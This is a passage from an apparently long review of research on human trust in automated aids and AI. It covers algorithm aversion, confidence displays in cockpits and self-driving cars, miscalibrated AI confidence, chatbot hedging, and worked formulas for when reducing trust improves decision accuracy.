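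The explanation raised trust, so the finding does not count against letting people experience errors. Trainers can still explain why errors happen, but an explanation is more likely to help if users can tell when it applies. Suppose a trainer says that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers, and the trainee then practises on shaded and unshaded slides and learns how often the aid is wrong on each. The trainee now has a reason to doubt the aid on shaded slides and accept its answers on the rest, so the effect on trust would be selective. A trainee who hears only that shadows cause errors can excuse them but doesn't know how common they are.

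### Errors that users never notice

Bahner and colleagues took care to make sure that trainees noticed each failure. People who use chatbots at work or at home usually have no trainer and no record of faults, so they may overlook many wrong answers. De Visser and colleagues gave overlooked mistakes as an occasion for dampening trust.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 800 online participants that shows how easily people miss some kinds of flaw in a language model's reasoning. Each participant saw an image and a short text about a moral situation, along with the model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning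 contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell least for the missing step, which was also the flaw people noticed least. Even the 39 percent figure probably overstates how many spotted it, because 15.5 percent reported an error in reasoning that had none. Participants also had to say whether there was an error before they rated their trust, and readers who aren't asked may notice fewer errors. A confident tone made participants less likely to report errors but left their trust about the same.

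The averages combine people who noticed the flaw with people who did not, so they do not show how much each group trusted the system. Participants who reported an error tended to trust the system less, but the influence could run in either direction, since people who dislike a verdict may search harder for mistakes in its reasoning. Trust was much more closely related to agreement with the verdict than to detecting errors. The experiment also does not measure how often people accepted wrong answers, because the flaws were in the reasoning, and a flawed argument can still reach a defensible verdict.

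Even people who know chatbots make mistakes often report that their trust has not changed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used such models, 82 percent knew about hallucinations and 68 percent said they had encountered them. Forty-nine percent reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a minor loss of trust and 31 percent a significant loss.

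Participants whose trust did not change may not have trusted ChatGPT too much to begin with. One had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and someone who expected errors had little to revise. Ryser and colleagues interpret the answers overall as evidence that people calibrate their trust to the context. Some participants did describe adjusting their trust, but mainly according to how much the answer mattered. One said that they trusted ChatGPT completely when it was acceptable to be wrong, and 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct. It is sensible to be more careful when the stakes are high, but this is not calibrated trust, because a chatbot does not become less accurate when the question is more important. The survey also relied on self-reports and did not test which answers participants accepted.

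The study also gave a little accidental evidence of how users react when they are shown an error. Its questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and a few participants who had not known about the problem seem to have lost trust on seeing it. One wrote that every answer they had received from AI now made them feel insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. These reactions may have been brief, but they are closer to the general distrust of the students studied by Dzindolet and colleagues than to the careful checking of the Berlin operators. Showing people an error without giving them a way to check for others like it may push some of them towards disuse.

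A developer could instead give users a review of past errors and practice in finding them. Someone would first have to find the errors, and the most common may be the hardest to find. Park and colleagues examined the ordinary reasoning of six models and found that missing steps were the most frequent flaw. Models asked to detect flaws were also much worse at noticing missing steps than contradictions or inventions. A review would therefore tend to contain the errors that are easiest to notice. If its lessons are as specific as those in Berlin, people who practise on invented citations will learn to check citations but will still accept answers that leave out something important.

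## A forecasting model abandoned after visible errors

The Berlin operators became more careful after their aid failed because they could check its next diagnosis against the readings. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who had no such check and could only use a statistical forecasting model or do without it. Many gave it up after seeing its mistakes, even when they had watched it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion".

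### The forecasting experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people at the Wharton School's behavioural laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read application details of real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from the same details.

Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

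Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, used the task of ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, on which the model had a bigger advantage. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90 to 97 percent larger when they ranked states. In every group, participants would on average have earned more by choosing the model.

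In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. The counts for the largest experiment come from *Reproducing the original findings*, an online guide with a reanalysis of the original data.

| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
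| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People were not significantly more likely to choose the model after seeing their own larger errors. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference in the smaller airline experiment could have been due to chance. Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect.

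In the largest experiment, nearly half of the people who had seen no forecasts also chose their own forecasts over the model's, so visible errors were not the only reason people rejected it.

### More realistic expectations, worse choices

Some participants overtrusted the model at first. In the largest experiment, people who had seen none of its forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about six. People who had seen it perform expected about 15. Seeing its errors therefore corrected part of their overtrust, which is the aim of trust dampening, but they then made worse choices.

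Participants' choices should have depended on whether the model was better than they were, not on whether it was as good as they had hoped. On average, those who had seen both sets of forecasts thought the model was off by 6.5 ranks and they were off by 8.3. They were about right about their own error, but the model was off by only about 4.3. Although their average estimates still favoured the model, 58 percent of them bet on themselves. Some may have thought they were better than the model, which the averages wouldn't show, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

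A warning can have the same effect if it makes users doubt the machine but leaves them overconfident in themselves. Participants who saw the model perform lost confidence in it in all four experiments, while those who saw a human perform lost confidence in the human in only one. One reason may be that people expect humans to improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven experiments that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes.

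### Letting people adjust the forecasts

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they have some control over its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' results on a mathematics test, after telling them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered in a later experiment, where 71 percent used the model when they could move its forecasts by ten percentiles and 68 percent when they could move them by only two. People who could adjust the forecasts also kept more confidence in the model after it erred.

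*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could make limited adjustments, 74 percent chose the model, compared with 51 percent when they could not. Graphs of how the model reached its predictions made no significant difference. A designer who discloses a model's error rate could therefore allow limited adjustments to keep people from abandoning it, but should not expect an explanation to have the same effect.

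Using a model more does not always lead to better decisions. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people change 10 of 20 forecasts as much as they liked raised the share who chose the model from 47 to 77 percent, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Many people had made the model's forecasts worse.

### How common algorithm aversion is

Later research suggests that people's aversion to algorithms is real but usually modest. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments on consumers' responses to AI, with about 76,000 participants. The average aversion was small, at 0.21 standard deviations, and varied with the setting and the research methods. Another analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and the task does not call for personal treatment, according to MIT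 Sloan. Both analyses cover attitudes to AI in general, so they do not show how people react after watching a system fail.

People may judge algorithms' errors harshly partly because algorithms are new to the work. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports a study in which 594 people judged a fictional admissions officer or algorithm that had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. On a scale from one to six, people rated the algorithm's error 0.78 points more serious than the human's when they read that humans usually did the job. The gap shrank to 0.31 points when they read that algorithms usually did it. If this holds outside fictional cases, people may become more forgiving of AI errors as they get used to AI doing the work.

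But people can underestimate an imperfect aid even when they are told exactly how reliable it is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which this happened. In one, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, participants in a simulated warehouse used an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. Those told 75 or 60 percent underestimated its reliability, while those told 90 percent judged it more accurately. An honest statement of a system's limits can therefore lower trust too far.

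### When less trust means more right answers

Whether dampening improves decisions depends on the cases where the user and the system disagree, because accepting advice that matches the user's own answer changes nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when a user starts with the right answer and switches to a wrong one on the AI's advice.

Suppose a task has only two possible answers, so that whenever the two disagree, exactly one is right. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the system is right. If the user accepts a share *a* of its right advice and a share *b* of its wrong advice, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer is

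*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

The first term is right advice accepted and the second is wrong advice rejected. Dampening lowers *a*, which costs right answers, and lowers *b*, which gains them. It improves accuracy only if

(fall in *b*) × (1 − *p*) > (fall in *a*) × *p*.

The table applies this to 100 disagreements in which the system is right 70 times.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right answers |
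|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts 90% of all advice | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| User accepts 60% of all advice | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| User accepts 85% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 59.5 | 15 | 74.5 |

A uniform cut in acceptance from 90 to 60 percent prevents nine errors and causes 21. The selective cut prevents 12 errors and causes 3.5. Users who accepted everything would get 70 right, so users who indiscriminately accept 90 percent at the start would do better by trusting the system more.

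How often people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two-thirds of an AI's recommendations when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. They get every decision right if they override only its errors, but just a third right if they override only its correct answers.

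Dampening helps only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as it reduces acceptance of right advice, where *p* is the share of advice that is right. This ratio is 2.3 when *p* is 0.7 and 19 when *p* is 0.95. When *p* is 0.95, a warning that cuts acceptance of wrong advice by 40 percentage points does harm if it also cuts acceptance of right advice by more than about two points. If there are more than two possible answers, the ratio must be higher still, because a user who rejects wrong advice may then choose a different wrong answer.

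The value of *p* depends on the user as well as the system. If the system is right with probability *q*, the user with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, then

*p* = *q*(1 − *h*) / [*q*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *q*)].

For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, *p* is 0.86 for a user who would be right 60 percent of the time alone, 0.69 for one who would be right 80 percent, and 0.5 for one as accurate as the system. A warning that helps an expert might therefore harm a beginner.

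### When one error costs more than the other

Counting right answers weights all errors equally. If accepting wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the required ratio falls to *p*/[*k*(1 − *p*)]. With *p* at 0.95 and *k* at ten, it is 1.9 instead of 19. At that *p*, if *k* is above 19, even a warning that reduces acceptance of all advice equally is worthwhile.

In medicine, however, either kind of mistake can be the more harmful one. Suppose that missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and that an AI reading scans is right in 95 percent of its disagreements with a doctor. If the doctor suspects a tumour and the AI finds none, wrongly accepting the AI's advice means missing a tumour, so the required ratio is 1.9. If the AI reports a tumour and the doctor sees none, wrongly rejecting its advice means missing a tumour, so the required ratio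 is 190. A warning could therefore save lives when attached to the AI's negative findings but lead to deaths when attached to its positive ones.

### The case against dampening trust in capable systems

As AI systems become more accurate, they will be right in more of their disagreements with users. Unless users improve as fast, dampening will have to be increasingly selective to help. People also tend to underestimate imperfect aids, and Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people using automated advice under time pressure did worse than the automation would have done alone. If this is typical, developers should worry more about users who reject good advice than about those who accept bad advice.

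Experts may be especially prone to reject an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which aversion to algorithms was often stronger among experts, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people with more expertise relied less on a decision rule and performed worse. Rejecting a correct system can also be disastrous. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

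Kahn and colleagues also compared how 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education responded to AI advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier trials, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following the AI's wrong advice, compared with 18 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 percent of trials, and the public did so in about 45 percent.

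The figures for rejected advice seem to include trials in which participants already agreed with the AI, so they are weaker evidence of under-reliance than they appear. The cadets' 44 percent is 229 out of 516 trials, and only about half of the 516 involved correct advice, so cadets would have "rejected" nearly 90 percent of the correct advice they received. They had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in many of these trials they probably kept their answer because it matched the AI's.

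The AI's advice was also right only about half the time. When a system is guessing, *p* equals the user's own error rate, which would be about 0.23 for cadets who were as accurate as in practice. The cadets were right to keep their answers in most disagreements, so the experiment cannot show how trained people treat a system that is usually better than they are. The cadets were also not working experts, and the argument most needs evidence of experienced professionals overriding a highly accurate system.

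The experiment suggests that a caveat can change what trained people do. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public responded almost identically to both descriptions. But the cadet figures combine trials with right and wrong advice, so they do not show whether the caveat made cadets more accurate.

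There is still a case for dampening trust in very capable systems where errors are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues note that people may stop monitoring highly reliable automation, and that its failures can then have more severe consequences.

A system that is usually right may still be unreliable in a recognisable minority of cases. Suppose that users disagree with a system 1,000 times, and that it is right in 950 of those disagreements but in only 20 of the 60 that involve unusual cases. If a warning shown only on those 60 reduces acceptance of right and wrong advice alike from 90 to 60 percent, users lose six right answers and gain 12. If acceptance fell by the same amount across all 1,000 disagreements, they would lose 285 right answers and gain 15.

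## Confidence displays for pilots and drivers

A designer who wants to show a warning only on doubtful cases needs a way to identify them. Many automated systems compute how strongly the data support each answer, and a display can show that estimate as an uncertainty cue. A pilot might see a confidence level that rises and falls during the flight, and a driver might see a symbol that appears when fog interferes with the car's sensors.

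### Icing in a flight simulator

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots, each of whom flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the wings or tail and respond to it. Acting on a wrong diagnosis is dangerous because the two kinds of ice call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but pulls it up to recover from a tailplane stall.

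Fifteen of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time. This second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work. A pilot who has followed a wrong diagnosis can still recover by switching responses early enough, and seeing low confidence on the display may help them suspect the diagnosis sooner.

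The pilots in the comparison group had an accurate reliability figure, which served as a disclaimer. McGuirl and Sarter argue that pilots given only such a figure cannot decide case by case whether to follow the advice. Their experiment therefore tested a varying cue against a fixed one fairly directly, and pilots did better with the varying cue.

The stall counts also give some evidence on whether the display made pilots reject good advice. A pilot who overrules a correct diagnosis may choose the wrong recovery and stall, as may one who accepts a wrong diagnosis. Total stalls fell, so any harm from additional rejections of good advice was probably smaller than the display's benefit, though stall counts alone cannot show the size of either effect. The pilots were experienced professionals, unlike the students in most of the experiments described so far, but each group had only 15.

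### Drivers in fog

Drivers of partly automated cars may have to take over at short notice after a long period with little to do. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, wanted to keep drivers from believing that the automation was infallible. They displayed a schematic face with an uncertain expression among the instruments when the situation was unclear. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that the face increased the time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before an impact if nothing changes. They also describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, who used seven bars to show the level of uncertainty. Drivers who had the bars could look away from the road for longer than those who didn't, yet they took over faster.

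Kunze and colleagues tested a finer-grained cue. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes, while they searched for targets on a tablet. Changing fog moved visibility between about 1,000 metres and 90 metres. One group saw an animated heartbeat, with a number beside it that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red whenever the rate went up. At the end of the drive, in thick fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle and an alarm signalled the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before a collision.

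| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

The difference in reaction time was not statistically significant. Drivers with the heartbeat display seem to have done better because they already knew more about the traffic around them. When the fog thickened 40 seconds before the alarm, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, while the other group's hardly changed. They also answered more questions correctly about what was happening on the road when the researchers paused the simulation and blanked the screens earlier in the drive.

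All the drivers could see the fog, had heard that the car could fail, and had practised emergency manoeuvres. But only those with the heartbeat display reported less trust as visibility fell. The display apparently helped them connect the fog with the risk of failure.

However, drivers with the heartbeat display completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air, and reported more effort. Before the alarm they spent about 12 percent of their time looking at the display, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. They probably completed fewer tasks because they had to keep looking at it to avoid missing a change. Distrust of the car is a less likely explanation, since in clear air their trust was about the same as the other group's. The heartbeat did not raise the drivers' own heart rates or make them more frustrated.

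Drivers might stop looking at a confidence display after months of uneventful driving. Kunze and colleagues raise this possibility, citing earlier work in which drivers who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time missed changes in it. An experiment on a different kind of display suggests that the problem is worse with more reliable systems. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from an aid that was right either 65 or 90 percent of the time. Some participants saw more detail about how the aid had calculated its scores. People rejected good advice more often when the aid was less reliable, and the extra detail eliminated this difference. They also accepted bad advice more often when the aid was more reliable, but the detail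 did not reduce that, perhaps because people who expect an aid to be right seldom check its calculations.

A cue therefore has to reach people who are not looking for it. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that drivers can see in their peripheral vision. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) examines three designs meant to guide drivers' gaze back to the road when they are doing another task on a head-up display, which projects images into their view of the road.

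The heartbeat experiment also included only one failure, which occurred when the display showed the most uncertainty. It did not test what drivers would do if the car failed in clear air with the heartbeat at 50. A slow pulse might reassure them when they should be watching. Such failures are likely if the display measures only one source of trouble. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, points out that missing or faded road markings can also affect a self-driving car's performance. A display that responds only to fog would not detect them.

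### What makes a cue selective

A varying cue can work selectively even if the user has no idea which answers are wrong. In the earlier example, the system is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the user accepts 90 percent of its advice, which gives 66 right answers. A designer now marks 40 of the 100 answers "unsure". The user still accepts 90 percent of the unmarked answers but only 30 percent of the marked ones, and within each group is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice.

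| | Marks that track errors | Marks placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice marked "unsure" | 16 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Wrong advice marked "unsure" | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Right advice accepted | 76% | 66% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 42% | 66% |
| Right answers out of 100 | 70.8 | 56.4 |

When the marks track errors, acceptance of wrong advice falls by 48 percentage points and acceptance of right advice falls by 14. When the marks are placed at random, acceptance of both falls by 24 points, and the user does worse than with no marks at all. The user responds to the marks in the same way in both cases, so the larger drop for wrong advice comes entirely from where the system puts them. A disclaimer in effect marks every answer, so it cannot produce this difference.

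The condition for a benefit is simple when there are two possible answers. Let *s* be the share of wrong advice that carries a mark, *r* the share of right advice that carries one, and *d* the drop in acceptance that a mark causes. Acceptance of wrong advice then falls by *ds* and acceptance of right advice by *dr*. Putting these into the earlier inequality gives

*s*(1 − *p*) > *rp*,

where *p* is again the share of disagreements in which the system is right. The left side is proportional to the number of wrong answers that carry a mark, and the right side to the number of right ones. Marks therefore help only if most of the marked answers, among those the user disagrees with, are wrong. In the example, 24 of the 40 were.

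If accepting wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, marks are worthwhile wherever the system is right in less than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the marked disagreements, or about 91 percent when *k* is ten. A cockpit display might therefore reasonably prompt doubt about a diagnosis that is probably correct.

Displayed confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, or users cannot use it to tell them apart. It should also be calibrated, so that answers shown at 80 percent, for example, are right about 80 percent of the time. A system that is right 70 percent of the time could be calibrated by showing 70 percent on every answer, but this would be no more useful for judging a particular answer than the overall figure that half the pilots had.

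Users also have to act sensibly on the confidence figure. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then displayed its confidence that an enemy target was present, as a coloured bar with a percentage. The confidence levels were 25, 50 and 75 percent, and they matched how often a target was present. With the clearer images, students reported a target 34, 52 and 77 percent of the time at those levels, so their answers followed the display closely.

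Spain and Bliss nevertheless warn of a drawback. When a clear image contained no target, students reported one 63 percent of the time if the aid displayed 75 percent confidence, compared with 36 percent of the time when they had no aid. Some increase is sensible, however, because when a target is probably there, reporting one on weaker evidence produces more false alarms but fewer misses. The published averages imply that students were right on about 70 percent of these trials, but would have been right on 75 percent if they had reported a target every time. They seem to have given too much weight to their own one-second view rather than to the display.

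Students also interpreted the same confidence figure differently depending on how the researchers had described the aid. With the poorer images and 75 percent confidence displayed, they reported a target on 85 percent of trials if they believed the aid was highly advanced, and on 74 percent if they believed it was obsolete. Even if a designer calibrates the number, an impressive product description may lead people to give it too much weight.

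### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Miscalibrated confidence can mislead people without their noticing. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for all three groups of participants, but its average displayed confidence was 60 percent for one group, 70 for another and 80 for the third.

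| Average displayed confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

When the displayed confidence was off by ten points in either direction, participants lost 40 percent or more of the benefit they got from the AI. For example, a user who would be right about a photograph 75 percent of the time should usually overrule a system that is right 70 percent of the time, but will defer to it if the screen displays 80 percent.

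Overconfidence raised misuse from 28 to 41 percent, and underconfidence raised disuse, meaning the rejection of correct advice, from 73 to 83 percent. These cannot be the over-reliance and under-reliance rates defined earlier. If they were, people would have accepted 28 percent of wrong advice and 27 percent of correct advice, and could not have adopted 57 percent of all advice. The differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

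Only 26 percent of the participants with the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too high, and most of the others thought it was appropriate. The display changed what people did, but the three groups reported similar trust in the AI.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also found out after each photograph whether the answers were right, and saw the AI's overall performance at the end. This time 74 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and misuse fell. But they also rejected more correct advice, and the combined performance of person and AI did not significantly improve.

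When people learned that the AI was overconfident, their trust in its predictions and in its overall capability each fell by about one standard deviation. This drop appears misplaced, because the AI's answers were as accurate as before and only its confidence figures were inflated. The best response would have been to subtract about ten points from each figure and otherwise use the advice as before. Learning that the AI was underconfident also lowered trust in its predictions, even though the AI was right more often than its figures suggested. People seem to have treated any mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a sign of a poor system.

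Participants received the disclosure and the feedback together, so the experiments cannot show what a disclosure would do by itself. Seeing the AI make mistakes during practice probably does not fully explain the drop in trust, because people with the well-calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback and their trust did not fall significantly. The comparison is also between two experiments, and Li and colleagues randomly assigned people only within each one.

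If a developer knows that a system's confidence runs ten points too high, correcting the figure before displaying it is likely to work better than asking users to adjust for the error. The correction holds only in conditions like those in which the developer measured the error. For example, a correction based on tests in clear weather may still leave a car's displayed confidence too high in fog. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, stress that people must recalibrate their trust when a system's performance fluctuates. The displayed figures also need recalibrating when this happens.

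## Chatbots that say they are not sure

A chatbot can express uncertainty within its answer, with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The reader doesn't have to watch a separate dial or percentage, and many people find words more intuitive than numbers, though words are less precise. Hedges can make people accept fewer wrong answers. How much this improves their decisions depends on which answers are hedged and whether they can check them.

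### Eight medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people would know the answers to, and could consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. Kim and colleagues took these from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong.

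Kim and colleagues compared four groups. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the third group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the fourth, half the answers opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

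| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly changed all four measures, whereas impersonal hedges did not significantly change any of them compared with no hedges. First-person hedges made participants less willing to depend on the AI, but neither kind affected how competent, honest and well-meaning they thought it was.

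People without the AI did best, but this is weak evidence about real chatbots because the AI in the experiment was right only half the time.

### Right and wrong answers

The rise in accuracy suggests that the extra answers people rejected were mostly wrong ones. If they had rejected more of this AI's answers indiscriminately, they would have lost as many right answers as they avoided wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong answers separately, though they had not planned to. The table converts their accuracy figures into rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

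| | Accepted the AI's wrong answer | Rejected the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 17% |
| No AI (gave the same or the opposite answer unprompted) | 35% | 22% |

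Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced over-reliance by about eight percentage points and raised under-reliance by three. An impersonal hedge reduced over-reliance by 15 points but raised under-reliance by 12. People still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers, while 35 percent of people without any AI reached the same wrong answer.

Because the hedges were placed at random, they could not tell participants which answers were wrong. The selective effect most likely came from participants checking the answers themselves. When an answer carried a first-person hedge, 34 percent of participants reported searching the internet, compared with 23 percent when it did not, and fewer said that they had used the AI's answer. Thirteen participants wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search. Like the Berlin operators who could open the tank readings, they were able to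 check, and doing so led them to reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

Hedging would help less if the AI were more accurate. Let *q* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. On yes-or-no questions, a first-person hedge with the effects just described changes users' accuracy by 8.4(1 − *q*) − 3.0*q* percentage points. It therefore improves accuracy only when *q* is below about 0.74, or about 0.57 for impersonal hedges. On these figures, adding hedges at random to the answers of a system that is right 90 percent of the time would make users slightly less accurate.

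These limits are rough because they depend on small differences between uncertain estimates. Hedges also look better in the comparison between groups, because people in the first-person group rejected no more right answers than people who never saw a hedge. That would make the hedges worthwhile at any level of accuracy.

### Doubting the system or doubting the answer

Kim and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The two groups that saw hedges differed significantly only in their willingness to depend on the AI, not in accuracy or in how often they agreed with it. Comparisons of answers with and without hedges within each group showed a clearer effect for the impersonal wording, which lowered agreement from 85 to 71 percent. The first-person wording lowered it from 80 to 73 percent, which was not statistically significant.

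One explanation for both results is that "I'm not sure" leads people to doubt the system, whereas "It's not clear" leads them to doubt the particular answer. This fits participants' own explanations. About 21 percent of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to limitations of the AI, compared with 7 percent of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. If this explanation is right, a first-person hedge works partly as a disclaimer for the system's other answers, which would explain why the first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers even when those answers had no hedge. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

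A few participants thought the hedges were there to avoid legal responsibility or to comply with a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who believes this has no more reason to doubt a hedged answer than an unhedged one.

### What people infer from a model's prose

A developer who wants a chatbot to hedge its doubtful answers needs a way to measure doubt. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers are one such measure, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

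GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to its answer. For each trivia question, they prompted the model to check its answer and recorded the probability it gave to the answer being true. The model then wrote an explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

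Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's probabilities on calibration and discrimination. They measured calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A discrimination score of 50 percent means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

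| Discrimination between right and wrong answers | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People who read an ordinary explanation | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| People who read wording matched to the probabilities | 69% | 65% | 69% |

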